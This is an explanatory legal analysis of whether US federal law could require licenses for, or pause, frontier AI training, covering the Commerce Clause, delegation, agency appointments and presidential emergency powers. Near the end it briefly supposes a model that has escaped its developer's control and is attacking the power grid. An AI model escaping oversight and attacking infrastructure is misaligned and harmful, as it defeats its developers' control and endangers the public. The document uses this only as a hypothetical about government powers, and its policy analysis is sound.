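# Constitutional limits on licensing or pausing frontier AI development in the United States

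## What a license or a pause would be, and how a court would test it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build many of them, and Congress has never required those companies to get permission first. A license would be a legal requirement to get government permission before training, releasing or using a model. A pause would be a legal order to stop some or all frontier development, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. The Constitution and federal statutes would limit both. Some of these limits determine who in government may act, and others protect the companies and their users, mainly through freedom of speech, property rights and the right to fair procedure. Because Congress has enacted neither measure, lawyers have to reason from older cases on other subjects, such as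 steel mills and encryption software. How those cases apply depends a good deal on the stage of development at which the government intervenes.

### How a model gets built, and where government could step in

A model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training run is the long computation that sets them. In the first and longest phase, pretraining, a program gives the model a stretch of text and has it predict what comes next. The program measures the error, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced it, makes those changes and repeats the process with more text. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. At the end, the developer has a file of weights, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

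Lawmakers often measure a training run by counting its arithmetic operations. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, sets its threshold for a frontier model at more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 2.9 million days to reach that threshold, while 30,000 such chips together would need a little over three months.

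The government could intervene first at the hardware stage, by restricting chip sales or data center construction. Senator Bernie Sanders's Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes further laws. The next opportunity is the start of training, when a regulator has no finished model to test and must judge from plans, forecasts and the record of earlier models.

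The next stage is internal use. A developer can run a new model in-house before any customer has access to it, and can use it in research to develop the next model. A rule that covers only public release does not apply to this stage.

A developer can release a model in two ways. It can publish the weights for anyone to download, after which no order can recall the copies. Or it can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an app or an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model). The developer can cut off paid access at any time, so an order works after launch as well as before. The federal government has already intervened informally in a launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request until the administration approved a broad release.

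In *Governing AI R&D*, one of the few full legal treatments of AI licensing, Mark and Scher (2025) consider government controls at three of these points: training, the release of weights and API access. They place hardware outside the First Amendment and software in a gray area. If that is right, a limit on data centers would be less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than a ban on publishing weights.

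### Four kinds of measure

The words "license" and "pause" cover measures that differ a great deal in law. Suppose there is a developer called Acme.

- A license for each run: Acme wants to start a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It files a safety plan with the Commerce Department and may not begin until the department approves.
- A power to stop one model: Acme trains without asking anyone. In the ninth week testers find that the model can help design a pathogen, and the Secretary of Commerce orders Acme to suspend work on it for 45 days. Acme's competitors carry on.
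- A fixed pause for all developers: Congress forbids every company to start or continue a run above 10²⁶ operations from March 1 to August 31. There is nothing to apply for, and the law lapses on September 1.
- An open-ended ban: Congress forbids anyone to build a system that outperforms human experts in most fields, with no end date.

A license requirement keeps Acme idle until an official approves its work, while a stopping power lets Acme work until an official orders it to stop. This difference matters most if training or release counts as speech, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that make a speaker wait for approval. A stop order also singles out one company, which usually entitles that company to notice and some kind of hearing, while a statute that binds everyone alike usually carries no such right. The length of a pause matters for property claims, because six idle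 months cost Acme money, but a permanent ban could prevent it from ever using its equipment and research for their intended purpose.

Existing American licensing systems are more varied than the Acme example. Mark and Scher take three as models. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug from laboratory work through clinical trials to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve both the construction and the operation of a nuclear plant. An AI license could likewise come in stages, with one approval for training and another for release.

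Real proposals also mix the types. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) combines an open-ended ban on systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks with a pause on other advanced development until a new federal agency is running. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the bill as effectively a permit system.

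Some measures would slow development without stopping it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest making companies spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 70%, on serving outside customers, which leaves less for building new models. Another of their options would make companies wait after training a model before using it for AI research; their best guess for the wait is nine months. They also consider a ceiling on the risk a company may impose, with outside assessors to estimate that risk. Acme could challenge any of these measures on much the same grounds as a pause, though it would have a harder time showing that the government had shut down its work.

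### Why the question is live in late 2026

The idea of a pause goes back at least to March 2023, when an open letter called for six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter's only sentence on the law said that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not act. A year later, Rinehart (2024) complained in *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* that the debate had produced almost no legal analysis.

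On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic. They wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing AI development. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) interprets this as a request for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary. The statement does not propose a license or a pause, or specify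 what legal authority a slowdown would rest on.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the signatories, has since gone further. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of capabilities, and acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" without government support. In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined federal legislation while still calling a halt or pause "infeasible and undesirable". The legislation would let the government block both releases and internal training, in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in full in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Anthropic has also chosen to put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for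 AI guardrails in new essay*. A federal order imposing the same delay would raise a constitutional issue, but Anthropic's own decision does not, because the Constitution's protections for speech and property restrain governments, not private companies.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress by early December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that stalled legislation could start moving when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. President Trump is a serious obstacle. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) quotes posts in which he dismissed the danger as a "hoax" and wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY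 power over these companies". One of the first questions for a court would be how much power the government already has.

### The questions a court asks

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce orders Acme to stop a training run, and Acme sues. The court first asks whether the government had the power to issue the order. Congress may legislate only under powers listed in the Constitution, and for AI development the obvious candidate is the power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce. The executive branch needs either a statute or a power that the Constitution gives the president directly. In the classic case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), President Truman had ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so.

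If the Secretary cites a statute, the court checks whether Congress granted this power in it. General wording may not be enough, because the major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance. A halt to frontier training would probably qualify. In 2024, Rinehart searched the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense, and the president's emergency powers for a clear power to stop AI development. Rinehart found none and concluded that Congress would probably have to write one. Judges generally prefer to decide a case on a statute when they can, so they may strike down an order with a weak statutory basis without considering free speech.

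With authority settled, the court turns to Acme's rights. Acme might argue that training a model or publishing its weights is speech under the First Amendment, that the order took its property, or that the Secretary gave it no fair chance to respond. The property and procedure claims both rest on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law" or to take private property for public use without just compensation. The Fourteenth Amendment's due process clause begins "nor shall any State", so it would govern a license that California or New York required but doesn't apply to the Commerce Department.

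Mark and Scher analyze due process and equal protection under the Fourteenth Amendment, although the agencies they discuss are federal and the Fifth Amendment governs them. The error has little effect on their account of hearings, because courts apply largely the same rules under both amendments. It also matters little for equal protection. The Fifth Amendment does not mention equal protection, but the Supreme Court read that guarantee into the amendment's due process clause in *Bolling v. Sharpe* (1954). The error is still one reason to treat the paper with some care, and Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, presents the analysis as a starting point for later work.

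### Levels of scrutiny

Once a court has identified the right at stake, it decides how strong a justification the government must provide. That decision often practically determines the outcome.

Rational basis review is the easiest test for the government to pass. Any conceivable legitimate reason for the law is enough, even one that Congress never had in mind, and the challenger has to rule out every such reason. Courts apply this test to ordinary business regulation. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that kept opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription, while conceding that the law might be needless and wasteful in many cases. If training a model is simply an industrial process, courts would probably treat a license requirement in much the same way.

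Under intermediate scrutiny, a law must serve an important government interest and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. This test applies to many laws that affect speech without targeting its content. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest. It accepted that the act carried a message, but reasoned that the government needed the cards to run the draft, regardless of his views on the war.

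Strict scrutiny, the hardest test, requires the government to prove a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Few laws survive it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California cited studies linking violent video games to aggression to defend its ban on selling them to minors. The Court found that the studies showed correlation at best and struck the law down. If strict scrutiny applied, a government that wanted to stop a training run because of what the model might one day do would face a similar problem of proof.

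In speech cases, the choice between the two harder tests usually depends on whether the law is content-based or content-neutral. A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its subject or message. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona town let political signs be larger and stay up longer than signs directing people to events such as church services. The code was content-based because an official had to read a sign to know which rule applied, even though nobody had shown hostility to churches. A ban on models that will explain how to culture a pathogen comes much closer to naming a subject than a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, which refers to none.

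### Facial challenges, as-applied challenges and remedies

Acme can bring a facial challenge, arguing that the statute is invalid as written for everybody, or an as-applied challenge, arguing only that it is invalid on Acme's facts. Facial challenges are hard to win. The challenger must normally show that the law has no valid applications or, in a speech case, that its unconstitutional applications are substantial relative to its legitimate ones. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent back two facial challenges to state social media laws because the lower courts had considered a few familiar applications, such as news feeds, but not the others. An AI licensing statute could cover chatbots, protein models and weather models, so a suit filed on the day of enactment would face the same difficulty. An important exception covers laws that set no real standards for when an official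 may refuse permission to speak, which speakers may challenge on their face before applying for permission.

If Acme wins, the usual remedy is an injunction, a court order that forbids officials to enforce the measure. Because a lawsuit can take years and a pause may last only 90 days, the most important ruling is often on a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant within weeks. Acme would have to show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor it. The last point would be hard to prove if an official swears that the model could help kill people. An injunction may also protect only Acme. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a policy for people who are not parties to the case, though it left open whether they may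 still set aside an agency rule for everyone.

If an order took Acme's property, the normal remedy would be compensation, which Acme would usually seek in the Court of Federal Claims. The order would generally stay in force, because the Fifth Amendment allows the government to take property if it pays. If the order violated the First Amendment, Acme could generally get it lifted but could not make the government pay for the profits lost in the meantime.

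## Congress's power to require a license, and how much it may delegate

Suppose Congress requires Acme to get a license from the Commerce Department before starting a training run above 10²⁶ operations. Acme owns its chips, keeps them in one data center in Ohio and never lets the weights leave the building. Acme would very likely lose if it argued that Congress has no power over the run because the run crosses no state line.

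### Why the Commerce Clause reaches a training run

The Supreme Court rejected much the same argument in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, planted 23 acres of wheat under a federal quota of 11.1 and argued that the extra grain was for use on his own farm. The Court upheld the penalty for exceeding the quota, reasoning that a farmer who grows his own wheat buys less from others, and if many farmers do so, the national price falls. Filburn's own effect on the market was trivial, but Congress could consider the combined effect of all such farms.

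*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) arose after federal agents destroyed six marijuana plants that a California patient grew at home for her own medical use, as state law allowed. The Court again sided with the government. Congress needed only a rational basis for concluding that home-grown marijuana, left outside federal control, would substantially affect the interstate market, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Gonzales v. Raich*. Justice Scalia went further in a concurrence that the Cato Institute's *Gonzales v. Raich* discusses. He argued that Congress may regulate even local activity that does not itself substantially affect interstate commerce, if that is necessary to make a wider regulation of that commerce work.

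Acme's case is weaker than Filburn's. Acme buys chips from other states and countries, spends enormous sums on them and probably means to sell access to the model nationwide. If it kept the model for its own staff, it would be like Filburn eating his own wheat, supplying itself with something it could otherwise buy. The federal law in *Raich* banned marijuana outright, so the commerce power would support a pause as well as a license.

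The commerce power has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools. The government had argued that guns lead to crime, which raises insurance costs and hurts the economy. Five justices rejected that argument because it would let Congress regulate anything, and because carrying a gun is not an economic activity. Training a frontier model is an economic activity. A university that trained a very large model purely for research would have a slightly better argument against regulation, but Congress could still cover it if exempting it would undermine the licensing scheme.

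The other limit comes from *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the challenge to the Affordable Care Act. Five justices concluded that the Commerce Clause does not let Congress force people into a market by making them buy health insurance, although the Court upheld the requirement as a tax. A license requirement is different because it applies to companies that have already chosen to train models. The precedent would matter more if Congress ordered a company that builds no models to lend its chips to government testers.

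Some judges would like a narrower commerce power. In her *Raich* dissent, excerpted in Princeton University's *Gonzales v. Raich*, Justice O'Connor warned that constant deference to Congress would leave little of the idea of enumerated powers. But even a Court that took her warning seriously would find it easier to limit Congress's power over other activities than over an industry that sells to customers in every state.

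### Reactors, drugs and aircraft

Acts of Congress authorize the federal licenses for reactors, drugs and aircraft. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to refuse a license that it believes would endanger public health and safety or national defense, and leaves most of the engineering standards to the commission.

In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), a union challenged a construction permit for a reactor on Lake Erie. The Atomic Energy Commission had let construction begin and planned to make its final safety finding before the reactor operated. The Supreme Court upheld the permit. Under a staged AI license, a regulator could likewise approve training based on a credible plan and make a firmer finding before release. The analogy is imperfect because a reactor without fuel is harmless, while a developer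 can use a half-trained model and a thief can steal it. Mark and Scher would require AI developers, like reactor builders, to build in accident prevention. For example, developers would keep the computers off outside networks and guard the weights against theft.

A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds that it is safe and that there is substantial evidence it works, but the company may start human trials 30 days after filing its plan unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". A rule for training runs similar to the one for trials would stop a slow or understaffed regulator from imposing a pause by doing nothing.

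Congress requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set minimum safety standards for aircraft and to certify any design that meets them. The agency has long relied on people outside government, including manufacturers' employees, to do much of the checking.

These laws are good evidence that Congress can make a company wait for approval and leave the technical details to specialists. They offer little guidance on free speech, because nobody argues that building a reactor is a form of expression.

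### How much Congress may leave to an agency

Congress would have to leave an agency most of the work of deciding who gets a license. Article I of the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not pass it on. But the Supreme Court has never required Congress to settle every detail. In *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), it let the president adjust tariffs to match differences in production costs at home and abroad, because Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle" for him to follow.

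The Court has struck down statutes on this ground in only two cases, both from 1935. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, Congress had let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced in excess of state quotas, without indicating when he should. In *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, it had let him approve codes of conduct for practically any trade, with little guidance beyond a general wish for economic recovery. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the latest case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the doctrine "remarkably lax". It recounts how four justices in *Gundy v. United States* (2019) signaled support for reviving the doctrine, and how the hoped-for revival did not happen.

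The Supreme Court most recently considered how much power Congress may delegate in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from phone companies, which pass the charge on to customers, to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no rate or cap, and Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that this gave the FCC an unlimited power to tax. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Justice Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries it may not cross, and she found that it had done both. The FCC may collect only what is "sufficient" for the program, which rules out too much as well as too little. Congress had also specified whom the program serves and limited it to services that are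 affordable, essential and already in wide use.

Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, dissented. He saw the charge as a tax, and could find no case in which the Court had let an agency impose a domestic tax unless Congress had set the rate or at least a cap. He wrote that the companies' rate had climbed from under 4% of the relevant revenue in 1998 to nearly 37%, without any change in the statute. Much of this argument would not apply to an AI license, which is not a tax. But Acme's lawyers would quote Gorsuch's statement that Congress must give far more detailed instructions when it wants an agency to regulate an entire industry. They would also quote the majority's agreement that an agency needs more guidance when its actions affect the whole national economy.

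The government would quote Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority and wrote separately that the nondelegation doctrine plays an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy. His view could help a statute aimed at weapons and cyberattacks more than one aimed at harms such as job losses.

### Two licensing clauses

The doctrine is easier to judge with a text to apply it to. Here are two invented clauses.

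- The "safe" clause: "The Secretary of Commerce shall license frontier models that are safe."
- The detailed clause: "No person may begin a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations without a license. The Secretary shall grant a license within 60 days unless the Secretary finds, from tests of the developer's earlier models and a review of its security plan, a substantial likelihood that the new model would enable a person without specialist training to build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage by cyberattack."

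The "safe" clause doesn't specify which harms count or how much risk is too much. The Secretary could call a model unsafe because it helps with bioweapons, gives bad medical advice or upsets teenagers, picking whichever reason suited the case. But the Court has upheld statutes that directed agencies to regulate in the "public interest", or to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". It read those phrases alongside the rest of the statute. The "safe" clause would probably survive as part of a long act with definitions and findings about mass-casualty weapons, but as the whole act it would have little more content than the law in *Schechter*.

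A court might also uphold the statute by reading it narrowly. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), which concerned limits on benzene in workplaces, four justices said that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, and read the workplace safety law to require a finding of significant risk before the agency could act. Under a similar reading, Acme might win its case because the Secretary had made no such finding, but the statute would remain in force.

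The detailed clause should pass comfortably. Congress has named the activity, the harms, the evidence and the degree of likelihood, so a judge can check whether the Secretary obeyed. The Secretary must still make a forecast about a model that does not yet exist, but Congress may delegate some policy judgment of that sort. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill introduced by Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators, came fairly close to such a clause. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cyber operations. A new office in the Commerce Department would have reviewed them for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

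The list of harms provides most of the statute's protection against a nondelegation challenge. In *Consumers' Research*, the majority ridiculed the idea that a number alone makes a delegation valid, since Congress could then let the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion. By the same reasoning, a statute that set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but let the Secretary refuse licenses for any reason would still be vulnerable.

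Thresholds also go out of date. Under the Romney bill, the Secretary would have sent Congress recommended changes to the definition at least every two years, and only Congress could have adopted them. Congress could probably also let the Secretary change the threshold directly, to keep covering models that pose the named risks. The FCC's statute describes the subsidized services as an "evolving level", and the majority saw no problem with that because the FCC must apply the same criteria even as technology changes.

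A pause raises less of a delegation problem if Congress imposes it directly and sets the dates itself. If Congress lets the president halt frontier training whenever he likes, the law closely resembles the oil ban in *Panama Refining*. The government could cite a 1794 act, mentioned in Kavanaugh's concurrence, that let the president lay embargoes whenever he thought public safety required it. But that act concerned ships and foreign trade, where presidents have always had more discretion, so a drafter would do better to specify the conditions that start and end a pause.

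### Why an old statute would probably not be enough

Congress has not passed a licensing law, so an agency might claim the power to require licenses under an existing statute. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on unfair business practices under a 1914 law, could declare it unfair to train a frontier model without its permission and start issuing permits.

The major questions doctrine limits an agency's ability to claim major new powers under a broad statute. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), on the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had authority to set emission limits based on the "best system of emission reduction", and it decided that the best system was to shift electricity generation away from coal. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* explains that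 the Court found the EPA's statutory mandate too broad to support the plan and demanded "clear congressional authorization". Chief Justice Roberts was suspicious because the agency had found a vast new power in an old, little-used provision and Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program.

An AI licensing scheme under the 1914 act would invite all of those objections. In discussing whether federal agencies could displace state rules, the law firm MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* notes that a court may doubt whether so old a law should apply to recent AI tools. The FTC could not easily avoid the doctrine by suing developers one at a time instead of writing a rule. Capozzi (2026) collects cases in which the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to agencies' in-house decisions and lawsuits, including an 1897 suit against a railroad.

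Judges also no longer have to accept an agency's reading of a statute on ordinary questions of meaning. For forty years, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), they accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The ruling applies to new laws as well as old ones, so a judge would decide what "safe" means under the "safe" clause unless Congress expressly left that judgment to the Secretary. *Loper Bright* allows Congress to do that, but the more it leaves to the Secretary, the stronger Acme's nondelegation argument becomes.

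The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing models would "almost certainly require new legislation". It also lists existing laws that could provide some of the needed authority, and finds the Defense Production Act and the export control rules among the most promising.

Those two laws support the best contrary argument. Congress wrote them in broad terms for national defense, and the export rules already require licenses, so an agency that used them would not be claiming a new kind of power. Kavanaugh wrote in *Consumers' Research* that the Court has never applied the major questions doctrine in national security or foreign policy cases, because Congress usually means to give the president flexibility there. In the tariff case of February 2026, Roberts rejected any exception to the doctrine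 for emergency statutes or foreign affairs, as Reason (2026) reported, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The Court has also let agencies rely on old, general language when the new rule resembled earlier ones. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), it allowed a vaccine requirement for staff at hospitals that take federal money, because the government had long attached health and safety conditions to that funding.

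The argument is reasonable for a narrow order, such as a control on sending weights abroad, but much weaker for a general license to train. An American company that trains a model in Ohio for American customers is not obviously exporting anything, and no president has used the Defense Production Act to require a whole industry to get permission to make its products. A new statute with a clear license requirement would remove the main objection. Disputes would then be about its scope, such as whether a power to license training runs also covers data centers.

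### Private evaluators

The government employs few people who can test a frontier model, so Congress may want private organizations to do it. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would use licensed verifiers. Acme could object if a private organization exercised government power over it.

The objection goes back to *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let a group of large coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry, and the Court struck the law down because it put companies under the control of private competitors. Congress then passed a new law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices, and a federal agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

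The Supreme Court reasoned the same way in the phone case. A private nonprofit company estimates the subsidy program's costs and adds up the carriers' projected revenue, and the FCC uses those figures to set the charge. Consumers' Research objected that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's work. The Court replied that how often the agency approves the company's recommendations does not matter, as long as they cannot take effect without the agency's consent. Justice Jackson, in a concurrence, doubted whether the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation.

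Legally, the safest design is for a private evaluator to test the model and report to the Commerce Department, which then decides. Courts would probably uphold this arrangement even if the department accepted every report. It would be far riskier to bar developers from training without a certificate from a private laboratory and give them no appeal to an official. The challenge would usually come from a developer that was refused a certificate, since one that received it would have no reason to sue. Congress could reduce the risk by copying aviation law, which lets anyone affected by a private examiner's decision ask the FAA to reconsider it.

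If Acme's rivals funded the evaluating laboratory or sat on its board, the facts would start to resemble *Carter Coal*, and Acme could add a due process claim that the decision-maker was biased. Gorsuch noted that question in his dissent because industry representatives and beneficiaries hold most of the seats on the phone program's board. Nobody had properly raised it, however. A statute that bound developers to whatever threshold a private standards group might adopt in future would have a similar weakness. An agency could avoid this problem by reviewing each new version of the threshold and adopting it under its own name.

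### Who appoints the licensing official, and who can fire them

An official who can refuse Acme a license exercises significant federal authority, so the Appointments Clause applies. The president appoints senior officers with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the president alone, a department head or a court appoint "inferior officers", who work under a superior's supervision. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court found that patent judges appointed by a department head could not make final decisions unless a Senate-confirmed official could review them. A licensing statute should therefore give a Senate-confirmed official the final decision. The Romney bill would have created such a post, an Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety.

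Many people would prefer that an independent commission issue the licenses, so that a president could not use them to reward or punish AI companies. Until recently Congress could have created one, because *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) let it bar the president from firing FTC members except for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct. In March 2025 President Trump fired two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any of these grounds. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the firings 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the president must be able to remove at will those who exercise executive power on his behalf.

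An AI licensing commission would almost certainly fall under that rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the Court treated issuing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in the government's name as executive power. A commission that licensed training runs would do at least some of these things.

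In a companion case, *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court did not allow the president to fire Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding job protection for the Reserve's governors because of the institution's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had not let Cook argue her case before firing her. Neither reading would do much to protect the members of an AI commission, which has no predecessor like the early national banks.

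Congress can still make political control harder. It could require a quorum before the commission acts, so that the Senate could block decisions by refusing to confirm new members, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. The Congressional Research Service lists both options and warns that they might slow an agency down or stop it from acting at all. That is a serious drawback for a commission that may need to halt a training run within days. Under a supermajority rule, a deadlock would keep Acme idle if it needs a vote to start, but would let it carry on if the commission needs a vote to stop it.

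With removal protection gone, the wording of the statute matters more. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax could fire an Under Secretary for refusing a license, and one with a grudge against a company could demand a refusal. Under the detailed clause, Acme could at least show a judge that the Secretary's findings did not match the test results. If Congress later wanted to repeal the scheme, the president could veto the repeal, a problem Justice Gorsuch raised about agencies in general in *Slaughter*. An expiry date in the original act would avoid this.

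### Whether the rules could keep up

Mark and Scher think approval regulation is lawful in principle but see agency procedure as its largest obstacle, because rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, answers the important ones and then usually waits at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. A major rule often takes more than a year, and a lawsuit can add several more years. A company might train a model and replace it in that time.

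Updating the definition of a frontier model raises the same problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that the end of *Chevron* and the rise of the major questions doctrine make it legally harder to update the definition quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating the large companies that develop frontier models rather than the models themselves, much as American law does with banks and insurers. Officials would then not need to write a new definition every time training methods changed, but they would still have to decide which companies to cover.

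Most of the delay comes from a statute, which Congress can change. Congress could write the first threshold and the first tests into the act itself, effective on enactment. For later changes, it could let the agency put interim rules into effect at once and take comments afterwards. The "good cause" exception already allows this in some emergencies, but courts read it narrowly, so express permission would be safer. Congress could also have the agency decide each license directly under the statutory standard, without waiting for a complete rulebook. Acme would still have a constitutional right to fair treatment in its own case.

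An AI agency could update its threshold the way the FCC updates the phone program's charge. Every quarter, the FCC applies a standing formula to new figures and publishes the result, which takes effect after 14 days unless the agency changes it. The AI agency could also write a formula in advance, perhaps linking the threshold to the smallest training run that had recently produced a model able to pass a set of dangerous-capability tests, and publish a new number every quarter. The Court upheld the phone program only against a delegation challenge and did not decide whether 14 days is enough notice, so Congress would be wise to authorize the short timetable in the statute.

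Congress could not let one of its chambers or committees cancel a new threshold to save time. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court struck down a one-house veto over deportation decisions, because Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and sending it to the president. Congress could instead commit to a quick vote on the agency's proposals, with no amendments and a short limit on debate.

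## What a president could do alone: the Defense Production Act and emergency powers

A president who wanted to stop frontier training within days could not wait for Congress to pass a licensing law and would have to rely on an existing statute or the constitutional powers of the presidency.

### A pause order under *Youngstown*

President Truman ordered the seizure of the steel mills in April 1952, a few hours before a nationwide strike was to begin. The Secretary of Commerce told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress twice, and Congress did nothing. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The government argued that the president had "inherent power" to act because a strike would endanger the nation.

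Justice Black, writing for the Supreme Court's majority in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), first looked for a statute that supported Truman's order. Two statutes did allow seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. The government called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome". In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants in labor disputes. Black also found no support for the order in the Constitution. He concluded that the president's authority as commander in chief over a theater of war did not extend to labor disputes at home, and that his duty to execute the laws did not give him the power to make them.

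Later courts have relied more on Justice Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. Jackson had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general and saw both practical advantages and grave dangers in undefined presidential powers. In a passage that Open Casebook reprints, he sorted presidential actions into three categories by Congress's position. A president has the most power when Congress has authorized the action. When Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, the president must rely on his own powers, in a "zone of twilight" where Congress may share them. A president has the least power when he defies the will of Congress.

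Suppose the president orders Acme and every other developer to stop all training runs above 10²⁶ operations for six months. If Congress had passed a law allowing this, the president's authority would be at its strongest, and Acme would have to rely on its rights to free speech, property and fair procedure to challenge the order. Without such a law, the government would try to show that an older statute already gives the president this power.

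If that failed, a court might treat Congress as silent. The president has considerable powers of his own in war and diplomacy, but little power over a company training a model in the United States. He would have a better case if a model had escaped its developer's control and was attacking the power grid. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court upheld the blockade of southern ports that Lincoln had ordered before Congress acted, because a president may resist an attack without waiting for permission. The same reasoning could justify shutting down the servers running the escaped model, but it would hardly justify a six-month halt for developers whose models were not involved in any attack.

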